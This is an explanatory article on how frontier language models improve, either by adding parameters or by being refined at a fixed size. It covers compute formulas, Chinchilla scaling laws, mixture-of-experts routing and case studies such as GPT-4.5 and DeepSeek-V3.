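# Growing frontier AI models versus improving them at a fixed size

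## What model size means, and the claim of two strategies

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text one small piece at a time. Most of today's AI assistants run on such models. Developers of the most capable ones, known as frontier models, can improve them in two broad ways. They can make a model larger, or they can keep its size about the same and use better training data, better training methods or more computing time for each answer. Developers spend money at different points under the two strategies, and anyone who forecasts AI from past trends in size and computing power needs to know which one a developer relies on. Outsiders can rarely look this up, because the leading American developers mostly keep the sizes of their models secret. "Size" also has more than one meaning, which has to be settled first.

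### Parameters, tokens and training

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. Nearly all large language models are Transformers, a 2017 design in which text passes through a stack of layers and each layer multiplies its input by grids of parameters. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for the parameter count of the standard design, which is about 12 × the number of layers × the width squared, where the width is how many numbers represent one piece of text inside the model. A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 therefore has about 1.5 billion parameters, and doubling its width would quadruple the count.

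Tokens are pieces of text that can be short words, fragments of longer words or punctuation marks. Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on web text containing 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and so picks up the structure of language and a great deal of knowledge about the world. The resulting base model can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training then tunes it to follow instructions, suit human preferences and improve at particular skills such as coding. This stage usually changes the values of the parameters but not their number, so two models of the same size can differ greatly in what they can do.

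A dense model uses every parameter to process every token, so one number describes its size. Much of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model consists of many sub-networks called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. Describing its size therefore takes both the total parameters, which the model stores, and the active parameters, which it uses on one token. The model's sparsity is the total divided by the active count. The hardware has to keep all the parameters readily accessible because the next token may need different experts, but it computes only with the active ones.

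### Counting the computation

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations), that go into training a model. For pretraining, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. When a model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so this "forward pass" takes 2N operations. Training adds a "backward pass", which works out how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. *CWM* (2025) shows that the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, or about 4N, because each layer needs two sets of calculations, one for its weights and one for its inputs. Together the two passes take about 6N operations per token, which is where the six comes from. A finished model answering a question needs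 only the forward pass, so it uses about 2N operations for each token it generates.

Kaplan and colleagues derived the formula for dense models. For an MoE model, N must be the number of active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) follows this convention in a table of open models. The table includes Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count instead would give a figure about thirty times too high.

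The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. Kaplan and colleagues calculate that attention increases the computation by a fraction equal to the text's length in tokens divided by twelve times the model's width. For a dense model with a width of 8,000 and a text of 4,000 tokens, this is about 4%, which is small enough to ignore. At 96,000 tokens, attention would take as much computation as everything else together, unless the designers had found a more efficient form of it. The formula also covers only pretraining, so a developer that does a lot of post-training can raise its total training computation without changing N or D.

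### Two open models compared

Two models from 2024 show how much the meanings of "bigger" can differ. Both are open-weight, meaning that their developers published the parameters, so their sizes are known. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, in July. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an MoE model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
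|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 405 billion | 671 billion |
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Sparsity (total ÷ active) | 1 | about 18 |
| Pretraining tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Pretraining compute (6 × N × D) | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Operations per generated token (2 × N) | 810 billion | 74 billion |

DeepSeek-V3 has about two thirds more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, but it uses only an eleventh as many on each token, and its pretraining took about 9% of the compute. The comparison depends on which parameter count is used for N. If N were the full 671 billion, the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, more than half again as much as for Llama 3.1 405B.

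The inputs hold up fairly well. Meta reports 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for its Llama model. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, an account from inside DeepSeek, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) estimate that training took about 250 billion operations per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 2,448 billion for the Llama model. The formula gives 222 billion and 2,430 billion. Their count assumes sequences of 4,096 tokens, so attention presumably explains much of their higher figure for DeepSeek-V3. By their figures, DeepSeek-V3 needed 9.7% of Llama's pretraining compute, which is still just under a tenth.

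Computing time gives a rougher check. The software developer Simon Willison compared DeepSeek's 2.79 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) with Meta's 30.84 million, again a factor of eleven. GPU-hours depend on the chip and the numerical precision as well as the number of operations, and DeepSeek saved some by doing part of the arithmetic in a compact 8-bit format. Willison also lists DeepSeek-V3 at 685 billion parameters instead of 671 billion, so even a published total depends slightly on what one counts.

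DeepSeek's cheaper model was no weaker than Meta's. Willison placed its benchmark scores level with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's best model, and Zhao and colleagues maintain that MoE models match or beat dense ones at a fraction of the computation. These two models alone are not enough to support that broader claim. Meta and DeepSeek used different data and post-training, and DeepSeek had five more months to learn from others, so the comparison cannot show how much of the saving came from the MoE design. Meta chose a dense model to keep training stable at a scale it had not tried before.

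### The claim that developers have split

Frontier models grew for several years. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, traces the rise from 117 million parameters in OpenAI's GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, though the GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate. He argues that the trend reversed in 2023, and guesses from speed and price that GPT-4o, a better model than the original GPT-4, has only about 200 billion parameters. So by the end of 2024 there was already a case that a leading developer could improve its models while shrinking them.

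In May 2026 the researcher Ivica Nikolić inferred minimum sizes for 21 closed models from how well they complete famous texts, and argued that the results point to two strategies. On this reading, Anthropic and Google keep enlarging their models, while OpenAI and Alibaba, the maker of the Qwen models, follow a strategy that "halts parameter growth to focus on optimizing a fixed model capacity". Nikolić allows that Anthropic's and Google's results may come from "dense-equivalent routing", in which an MoE model uses more of its parameters on each token, instead of from a larger parameter count. The newest OpenAI model in the study was GPT-5.4, and OpenAI has since moved on to its GPT-6 series.

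Evidence cannot confirm or refute a "strategy" directly. It can answer narrower questions.

Total parameter counts are often growing among open-weight models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger of that generation's two models, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 2.4 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. The smaller, V4-Flash, has 284 billion, fewer than V3. Whether DeepSeek's models grew therefore depends on which one is treated as V3's successor. The same problem arises with closed developers, who sell several sizes under one family name. A fair test compares models in the same position in the range.

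Growth in active parameters has to be considered separately from growth in total parameters, because only active parameters set the computation per token. V4-Pro uses 49 billion, only 1.3 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. A model with more total parameters can even have fewer active ones. *Beyond Query Memorization* (2026) lists Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 1 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters, and an updated DeepSeek-V3 at 671 billion and 37 billion. Kimi K2 therefore needs more storage but less computation per token. Among the five recent open-weight models in a table in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the one with the largest total, 975 billion, uses 41 billion parameters per token, while one with 550 billion uses 55 billion. A developer may therefore be growing its models by one measure while barely changing their size by the other.

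A new model can be larger and better than its predecessor without size being the reason it is better. Meta's 70-billion-parameter model stayed the same size from Llama 2 to Llama 3, but its training text grew from 1.8 trillion tokens to about 15 trillion, so by the formula its pretraining compute rose about eightfold. More recently, DeepSeek reported that the base model of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) performs on a par with V4-Pro's, though it lists V4.1-Flash's active parameters as 8B/16B and V4-Pro's as 49 billion. Post-training cannot explain the result, because these are base models, and DeepSeek points to more diverse training data. DeepSeek ran the tests itself, so the result calls for some caution.

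Finished models are harder to interpret. In the *K2-Horizon* table, a model with 375 billion total and 23 billion active parameters scores 1,441 on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of work tasks that take many steps. The 975-billion-parameter model scores 1,234 and one with 753 billion scores 1,498, so the ranking does not follow size. These scores mix the effects of size, data and post-training, and nobody can separate those effects using the scores alone.

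A developer can answer yes to one of these questions and no to another, so "dense growth" and "routing" are not alternatives it must choose between. Adding experts to an MoE model can increase its total size while its active part stays the same. The developer is then enlarging the model and saving computation at the same time. The same developer can also train on more or better data and let the finished model reason for longer. Companies can differ in how they combine these methods.

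### Routing tokens and routing queries

The word "router" has a second use, which has caused confusion about size before. The router in an MoE model is part of that model and selects experts for each token at successive layers. Each expert is only a piece of the network and could not answer a question by itself. A model router sends each query to one of several complete models.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the best-known example. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that picks between them based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needs and any explicit request to think hard. Smaller versions take over when a user reaches a usage limit. Fortune (2025) reported that many users nevertheless took GPT-5 for a single new model. Sood (2026), in *ChatGPT Dots are getting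 smarter*, describes newer OpenAI assistants that choose among models including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra, and can switch between them within a single task.

Much like an MoE router, a model router saves computation by using the parts that need the most computation only for work that requires them. But it doesn't change the size of any model it routes to. A company could add a router and cut its average cost per answer while its largest model grew, stayed the same or shrank. Each model in the line-up may also be an MoE model with its own router.

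A product name is therefore a poor target for anyone trying to estimate model size from outside. Someone who types test questions into a routed chat service may get answers from two or three models and average them into a size that none of them has. With GPT-5, OpenAI also gave programmers direct access to the reasoning model and its smaller versions, each under its own name. A tester who queries one of these directly at least knows that all the answers come from the same model.

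## Why adding parameters raises capability, and what it costs

The case for larger models rests mainly on scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. They relate a model's size and the amount of text it learns from to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of 14% has a loss of about 2. A developer can fit a scaling law to small, cheap models and then estimate how well a large one will do before paying to train it.

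### The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls as a power law in size, data and compute, as long as neither of the other two is a bottleneck. Each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. They also found that as the compute budget C grew, the best number of parameters grew as C^0.73 and the best amount of data only as C^0.27, so most of the extra compute should go into size. Larger models learned more from each token, so the best use of compute was to train a very large model on relatively little text and stop well before it had learned all it could.

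Developers built models accordingly. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens in 2020. Two years later Microsoft and Nvidia had a model with 530 billion parameters, trained on 270 billion tokens.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) concluded that the large language models of the time were far too large for their compute budgets. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they fixed compute at nine levels, varied the model's size at each, and found that loss was lowest at an intermediate size. Smaller models had too few parameters to make good use of their training text, and larger ones used up the compute before they had trained on enough text. The best model size and the best amount of data both grew roughly as the square root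 of compute, at about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but it trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion and did better on nearly every task.

Several things explain the disagreement. Developers usually lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length. Most of the team's models were also much smaller than DeepMind's. The team also left embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into numbers, out of its parameter counts, though they make up a large share of a small model.

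Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by having only D training tokens.

The DeepMind team's constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI noticed that the constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the team's other two methods gave 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. The Epoch AI group recovered 240 data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. The DeepMind team then confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding β to 0.28 in the DeepMind paper had made the errors worse.

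| | E | A | α | B | β | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | about 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.0 | 0.3478 | 2,085.4 | 0.3658 | about 20 |

The 20-to-1 rule has held up in further checks at the scale of the original experiments. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original paper's parameter counts are ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the best ratio stays near 20 with any of the counts. The rule is less certain for much larger models. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the formula is inaccurate when a model is very large or very small for its data. The formula treats size and data as independent, but in their runs, growing both together helped more than it predicts.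 Adding an exponent that links the two cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% on their own largest runs, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on another group's runs. When extrapolated to frontier budgets, the two formulas give best ratios that differ by a factor of up to 100. None of the runs behind either formula used a model with more than 25 billion parameters.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule also minimises only the loss for a given training budget. The rule ignores the cost of running the finished model, so many developers now train smaller models on far more text.

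### Ten times the compute

Suppose a developer has ten times the compute used to train Chinchilla. The table shows how the scaling laws would divide the increase between parameters and training data, and how far the loss should fall.

| | Kaplan and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues, original constants | Besiroglu and colleagues, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in parameters | 5.4 times | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
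| Growth in data | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 3.1 times |
| Predicted fall in loss | 11% | 3.5% | 2.7% |

With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters give a size penalty of 0.082, and its 1.4 trillion tokens give a data penalty of 0.075. Adding E gives a loss of 1.974. The larger model would have about 228 billion parameters and 4.3 trillion training tokens. Each penalty shrinks by a third, and the loss falls to 1.921. The probability the model typically assigns to the correct token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%.

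Kaplan's law gives a much bigger improvement mainly because it has no E, so the loss could in principle fall to zero. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the trend must flatten before reaching zero. In the corrected formula, E already makes up 92% of Chinchilla's loss, and more compute can reduce only the other 8%. The two teams also used different text and tokens, so their percentages are only roughly comparable.

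How the developer divides this one increase in compute between parameters and training data hardly matters. Under the corrected formula, Kaplan's division gives a loss only about 0.001 higher than the best one. Repeating that division for years, however, wastes a lot of compute. Gopher's predicted loss is 2.000, against 1.974 for Chinchilla, and a developer who divided compute well could have matched Gopher with less than half the compute Gopher used.

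Training compute grows faster than model size because the data has to grow as well. A model with ten times the parameters needs about ten times the tokens, and so about a hundred times the training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a dense model with 1 trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. One with 10 trillion would need 216 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, about 340 times the compute Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B.

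### Diminishing returns, and what loss leaves out

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers Chinchilla's predicted loss by 0.053, the next by 0.035 and the one after that by 0.023. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Returns fall faster if only the parameters grow. With 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would have a predicted loss of 1.892, while a balanced model with a hundred times Chinchilla's compute would reach 1.886. Videau and colleagues found the formula unreliable for models with so many parameters relative to their data, so the precise figure for the infinitely large model means little. But Kaplan and colleagues also found that returns diminish when size or data stays fixed.

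The statistics of language may explain part of this. A few words are very common and many are rare, so a model that has learned the common patterns has to use further capacity on rare ones. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, derived a scaling law from this property alone, for a toy model that predicts each token only from the one before it. Their predicted curves closely matched experiments on two collections of real text. This makes the explanation plausible for large models, but a model this simple can't establish it.

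A fall in loss as small as 2.7% can go with a large change in what a model can do. Chinchilla's predicted loss is only 1.3% below Gopher's, but it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 82.3% to 71.6% on reading comprehension questions from high-school exams. Nobody could have predicted from the loss alone which tasks would improve. Both models scored 81.8% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of the MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics.

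Loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them have little to do with any particular task. Small improvements in per-step accuracy can also produce large improvements on tasks with many steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 50-step task without error about 8% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds about 61% of the time. Post-training also changes task scores, sometimes by much more than a tenfold increase in pretraining compute does.

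### From GPT-1 to GPT-4

OpenAI's early models fit the case for growth well. GPT-3 had about 1,500 times as many parameters as GPT-1, which came out two years earlier. GPT-4 (2023) reportedly has 1.8 trillion parameters, about ten times as many as GPT-3, but OpenAI has never confirmed that figure.

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, cites reports that GPT-4 had 280 billion active parameters and that OpenAI trained it on 13 trillion tokens. If these are right, training took about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 70 times GPT-3's compute. Active parameters would have grown by a factor of only 1.6 and training data by a factor of 43. OpenAI would therefore also have changed its method of scaling, putting most of the extra compute into data, and the headline figure of 1.8 trillion parameters would exaggerate how much size contributed.

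### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the best public test of growing a model without reasoning training, which is post-training that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) calls it the company's largest model and credits more compute, more data and improvements in design, but gives no parameter count. Waters (2025), in *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet*, reported that the accompanying white paper denied that GPT-4.5 was a "frontier model", and All Global News' *GPT-4.5 'Orion'* (2025) reported that OpenAI removed that sentence the same day.

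GPT-4.5 was clearly expensive. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had enough computing power and that the company had to train across several, "aiming for another 10x jump". OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists prices of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which Lockwood puts at 15 and 10 times GPT-4o's prices. According to Quartz, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman called the model "giant" and "expensive" and said the company could not offer it to all paying users at once because it was out of GPUs. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) reported that he also warned it "won't crush benchmarks".

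The table compares it with two models that reason at length before answering, o1 and o3-mini, and two that don't, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The SimpleQA figures come from the GPT-4.5 launch, and the rest come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* (April 2025).

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.1% | 36.7% | 48.1% | 74.3% | 87.3% |
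| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 46.0% | 69.5% | 66.3% | 75.7% | 77.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 33.2% | 38.0% | 54.6% | 41.0% | 49.3% |
| MultiChallenge (instructions in long conversations) | 27.8% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 44.9% | 39.9% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | – | 47% | 15% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, and by a wide margin on most. But o3-mini, a much smaller and cheaper model, was far ahead of GPT-4.5 in mathematics and clearly ahead in coding. GPT-4.1 also beat GPT-4.5 in both areas, and reasoning training can't explain that lead because neither model had it. GPT-4.1 was priced at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. GPT-4.5 still led in factual recall and followed difficult instructions better than GPT-4.1.

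Less than two months after launching GPT-4.5, OpenAI told programmers that it would switch off their access on July 14, 2025, because GPT-4.1 was as good or better on many important tasks at much lower cost. Paying ChatGPT users kept GPT-4.5 longer. In May 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on June 27, citing limited use of older models.

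Observers disagree about why GPT-4.5 disappointed. The pessimistic explanation is that making models larger was no longer worthwhile. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and saw this as "a big disaster". The article also reports that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, had more pretraining data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller rivals.

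Others think GPT-4.5 did about as well as anyone should have expected. tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, extrapolated it to ten times GPT-4's compute, and found that GPT-4.5 was on or above the trend. On this view, people were disappointed because OpenAI had released so many improved models since GPT-4 that the gain from size no longer stood out. The comparison relies on an estimate of GPT-4.5's compute and on another company's models, so it is suggestive at best. It is consistent with the arithmetic above, where ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 3%. Each of OpenAI's earlier whole-number generations had roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before.

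The economic explanation is the most convincing, and it holds even if scaling still works. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning training let developers match earlier performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match one with $200 million and $2 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure rough and says it varies by benchmark. Even a much smaller saving would have made another large pretraining run hard to justify when chips were scarce. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. According to Transformer, a GPT-5 that kept up the growth of earlier generations would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, which would probably have occupied about half of those GPUs for three months.

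### Further arguments for growth

Supporters of larger models have three more arguments, and GPT-4.5 is relevant to each of them.

The best-supported explanation is that larger models retain more of the rare facts in their training text. Learning a fact that appears only a few times does little to reduce the loss, so a model with too little capacity tends to lose it first. GPT-4.5's SimpleQA score is consistent with this: it answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, while o3-mini answered 15% correctly and, as Data Phoenix reported, gave false answers to 80.3%. Long reasoning does little to recover a fact the model never learned. Nikolić's size estimates depend on a similar link between parameters and memory.

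Size is only part of the explanation, because GPT-4.5 also had more training data. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but almost five times its training data, and it answered more questions correctly on two factual tests (31.5% against 24.5% on one, and 73.2% against 63.6% on the other). Gopher had the capacity to store more facts but was trained on too little text to use it. An assistant with web search can also look up many facts that its model did not retain, though it needs some knowledge to search well and to recognise a bad result.

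The second argument is that reinforcement learning, the main method of reasoning training, works better on a stronger base model. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. OpenAI made this argument for GPT-4.5, predicting that models with more pretraining would be a stronger foundation for reasoning. tmychow quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that models were scaled up because earlier ones "weren't smart enough" for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

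GPT-5 is evidence against any simple version of this. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including coding. Epoch AI's explanation is that reasoning training on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have needed more experiments, computing power and time than OpenAI could spare. The larger base might eventually have given a better result, but it was a worse choice under time pressure. A base model can also be made stronger without being made larger. The base model of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, from 2026, matches that of the much larger V4-Pro in the company's own tests, at least partly because of better data. To settle the question, a developer would have to give the same reinforcement learning to base models that differ only in size, and GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 differ in many other ways.

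Growth may also be worthwhile when a model has a large budget for each answer. Erdil expects a larger model to gain more than a smaller one as the budget rises, because the smaller one may lose track of a long argument or miss complicated patterns. tmychow adds that a larger model needs fewer reasoning tokens, so at some point it becomes cheaper to run. A model with ten times the active parameters does ten times the computation per token, so it has to use less than a tenth as many tokens to need less computation overall. At OpenAI's prices, GPT-4.5 would have had to use about one nineteenth as many output tokens as GPT-4.1 for its output to cost the same.

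Neither author offers measurements for this, and OpenAI's results don't provide any. The mathematics scores show that a small model with long reasoning can beat a much larger one without it, but the argument concerns two models that both reason at length. Erdil himself doubts that the advantage continues indefinitely. He guesses that models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters and plenty of computing time per answer will beat models with 100 trillion, because few customers could afford to run the larger ones.

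## Routing: more parameters without more computation per token

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model leaves most of its parameters unused on any one token, and researchers have spent several years measuring how much the extra parameters improve it.

### One MoE layer, step by step

Each Transformer layer has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. An MoE layer replaces the feed-forward network with many such networks, called experts, and adds a router, which is usually one small grid of parameters.

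Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, describe the basic procedure. A token reaches the layer as a list of numbers, x. The router multiplies x by its grid and gets one score per expert. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores, multiplies each one's output by its weight and adds the results:

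h(x) = Σ gᵢ(x) × fᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts, with g(x) = softmax(Wx + b)

Here fᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and W and b are the router's parameters.

Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two per token, and the router's scores are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.609, 0.224, 0.136 and 0.030, so the layer runs the first two experts and skips the others. If the first expert outputs 3.0 for one entry of the output vector and the second outputs −1.0, the layer's value for that entry is 0.609 × 3.0 − 0.224 × 1.0, or about 1.60. Many models first rescale the chosen weights to add up to 1. Here, that would make the weights 0.73 and 0.27, and the result would be 1.92.

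The weights also make the router trainable. Training works by small adjustments, and the weight on a chosen expert's output can change smoothly, which changes the expert's score. The top-k choice can't be adjusted this way because each expert is either chosen or not. As Clark and colleagues point out, training the router through the weights does not directly optimise which experts it chooses, though it works well in practice.

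Without some correction, a router can end up sending most tokens to a few experts. An expert that gets slightly more tokens early on learns more, so the router sends it even more, and the others stay nearly untrained. The model then stores many parameters that contribute almost nothing. Uneven loads also waste time, because the chips holding idle experts wait for the chips holding busy ones.

The usual remedy for uneven load across experts is an auxiliary loss, a penalty added to the prediction loss during training. A common form is the number of experts times Σ FᵢPᵢ, where Fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i and Pᵢ is the average weight the router gives it. With four experts and a perfectly even load, this equals 1. If every token goes to one expert, with an average weight of 0.9, it equals 3.6. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the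 penalty by 0.01 before adding it. A large multiplier would keep the load even but push tokens away from the experts best suited to them.

DeepSeek-V3 instead relies mainly on a small bias added to each expert's score. During training, the bias goes up for underused experts and down for overused ones. It affects which experts the router chooses but not the weights on their outputs. In the example above, a bias of 0.6 would lift the third expert's score from 0.5 to 1.1, ahead of the second expert's 1.0, but the weight on its output would still be based on 0.5.

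Some designs also cap how many tokens an expert can process at once, and tokens over the cap skip that expert. Ludziejewski and colleagues trained with such a cap and loosened it for testing.

Much of the benefit of routing comes from having more parameters, rather than from how well the router chooses experts. Clark and colleagues compared a learned router that forces an even load across experts, a router trained by reinforcement learning, and a fixed rule that picks an expert by dividing the token's ID number by the number of experts and taking the remainder. The first was best at every size, but even the fixed rule beat dense models with the same computation per token.

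### Small experts, shared experts and communication

Early MoE models had a few large experts. Newer ones have many small ones, which gives the router more combinations to choose from. A layer that picks 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible pairs. If the designers split each expert into four and the router picks 8 of the 64, the total and active parameters stay the same, but the number of combinations rises to about 4.4 billion.

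Dividing a model into smaller experts helps only up to a point. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 300 models trained at the Chinese company Ant Group. It defines granularity as twice the model's width divided by the expert's width. Loss fell as granularity rose to about 12, then began to rise again. Earlier work by Ludziejewski's group had found that finer experts were always better, but under its definition of granularity the smallest experts were twice as large. Tian and colleagues also found that coarser experts work better when the router is poorly balanced.

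Many models also have a shared expert that processes every token. It can learn the processing common to all tokens, so the other experts can specialise. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that models with shared experts clearly outperformed those without. Tian and colleagues found that shared experts had only a secondary effect, and recommend a single one for large models.

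According to *Kimi K2* (2025), 60 of the 61 layers in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 model are MoE layers, each with 384 routed experts and one shared expert. The model's width is 7,168 and each expert's is 2,048, so an expert of the usual type, with three weight matrices of that size, has about 44 million parameters. The routed experts therefore hold about 1.01 trillion of the model's 1.04 trillion parameters. Each token uses eight routed experts and the shared one in every MoE layer, or about 24 billion parameters. Attention and the other parts that every token uses bring the active count to 32.6 billion. Adding one routed expert to every MoE layer would add 2.6 billion stored parameters, but the only extra work per token would be computing one more routing score in each of those layers.

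That calculation leaves out communication. A model this large has to spread its experts over many chips, so in each MoE layer a token's numbers travel to the chips that hold its chosen experts, and the results travel back. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated this for Kimi K3, Moonshot's next large model, in 192 combinations of server layout, network settings and ways of dividing up the model. On average, communication took 89.4% of the time, and the share was even larger for the other three models in the study. The slowest combination took more than 15 times as long as the fastest, so good engineering can avoid much of the delay. These are simulations, and a careful operator would reject many of the combinations, but they show that a count of operations can miss most of the time an MoE model takes.

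### Scaling laws for sparse models

Clark and colleagues made the first large attempt to predict how much experts help. They trained 168 models, with up to 512 experts and 200 billion total parameters, and fitted this formula:

log L = a log N + b log Ê + c log N log Ê + d

L is the loss, N the number of active parameters and Ê the number of experts, adjusted so that its effect levels off at very large values. Adding experts always lowered the loss in the experiments. But the fitted c was positive, so experts help less as the number of active parameters grows.

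The formula also gives the size of the dense model that would match a routed model's loss. With the coefficients for the best router, a model with 5 million active parameters and 128 experts performs like a dense model about ten times as large. The factor falls to 3.8 at 1 billion active parameters and to about 1.6 at 100 billion. Clark and colleagues calculated that the benefit would vanish at 937 billion active parameters for this router, and at about 85 billion for the other two routing methods.

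This discouraging result depended on the amount of training data, which was 130 billion tokens for every model in the study, regardless of size. Clark and colleagues warned that their figures applied only at that amount and expected the cutoff to rise with more data. Tian and colleagues argue that the fixed amount left the MoE models undertrained, because at a given compute budget an MoE model does best with fewer active parameters and more tokens than a dense model.

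Later studies that varied the data reached a different conclusion. In *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple trained MoE models at several fixed compute budgets and varied the share of inactive experts. Sparser models had lower loss at every budget, with no sign that the benefit shrank as the budget grew. The best sparse models had more total parameters but fewer active ones, so the same compute covered more training tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same pattern at five budgets, using its own training runs and a different definition of sparsity.

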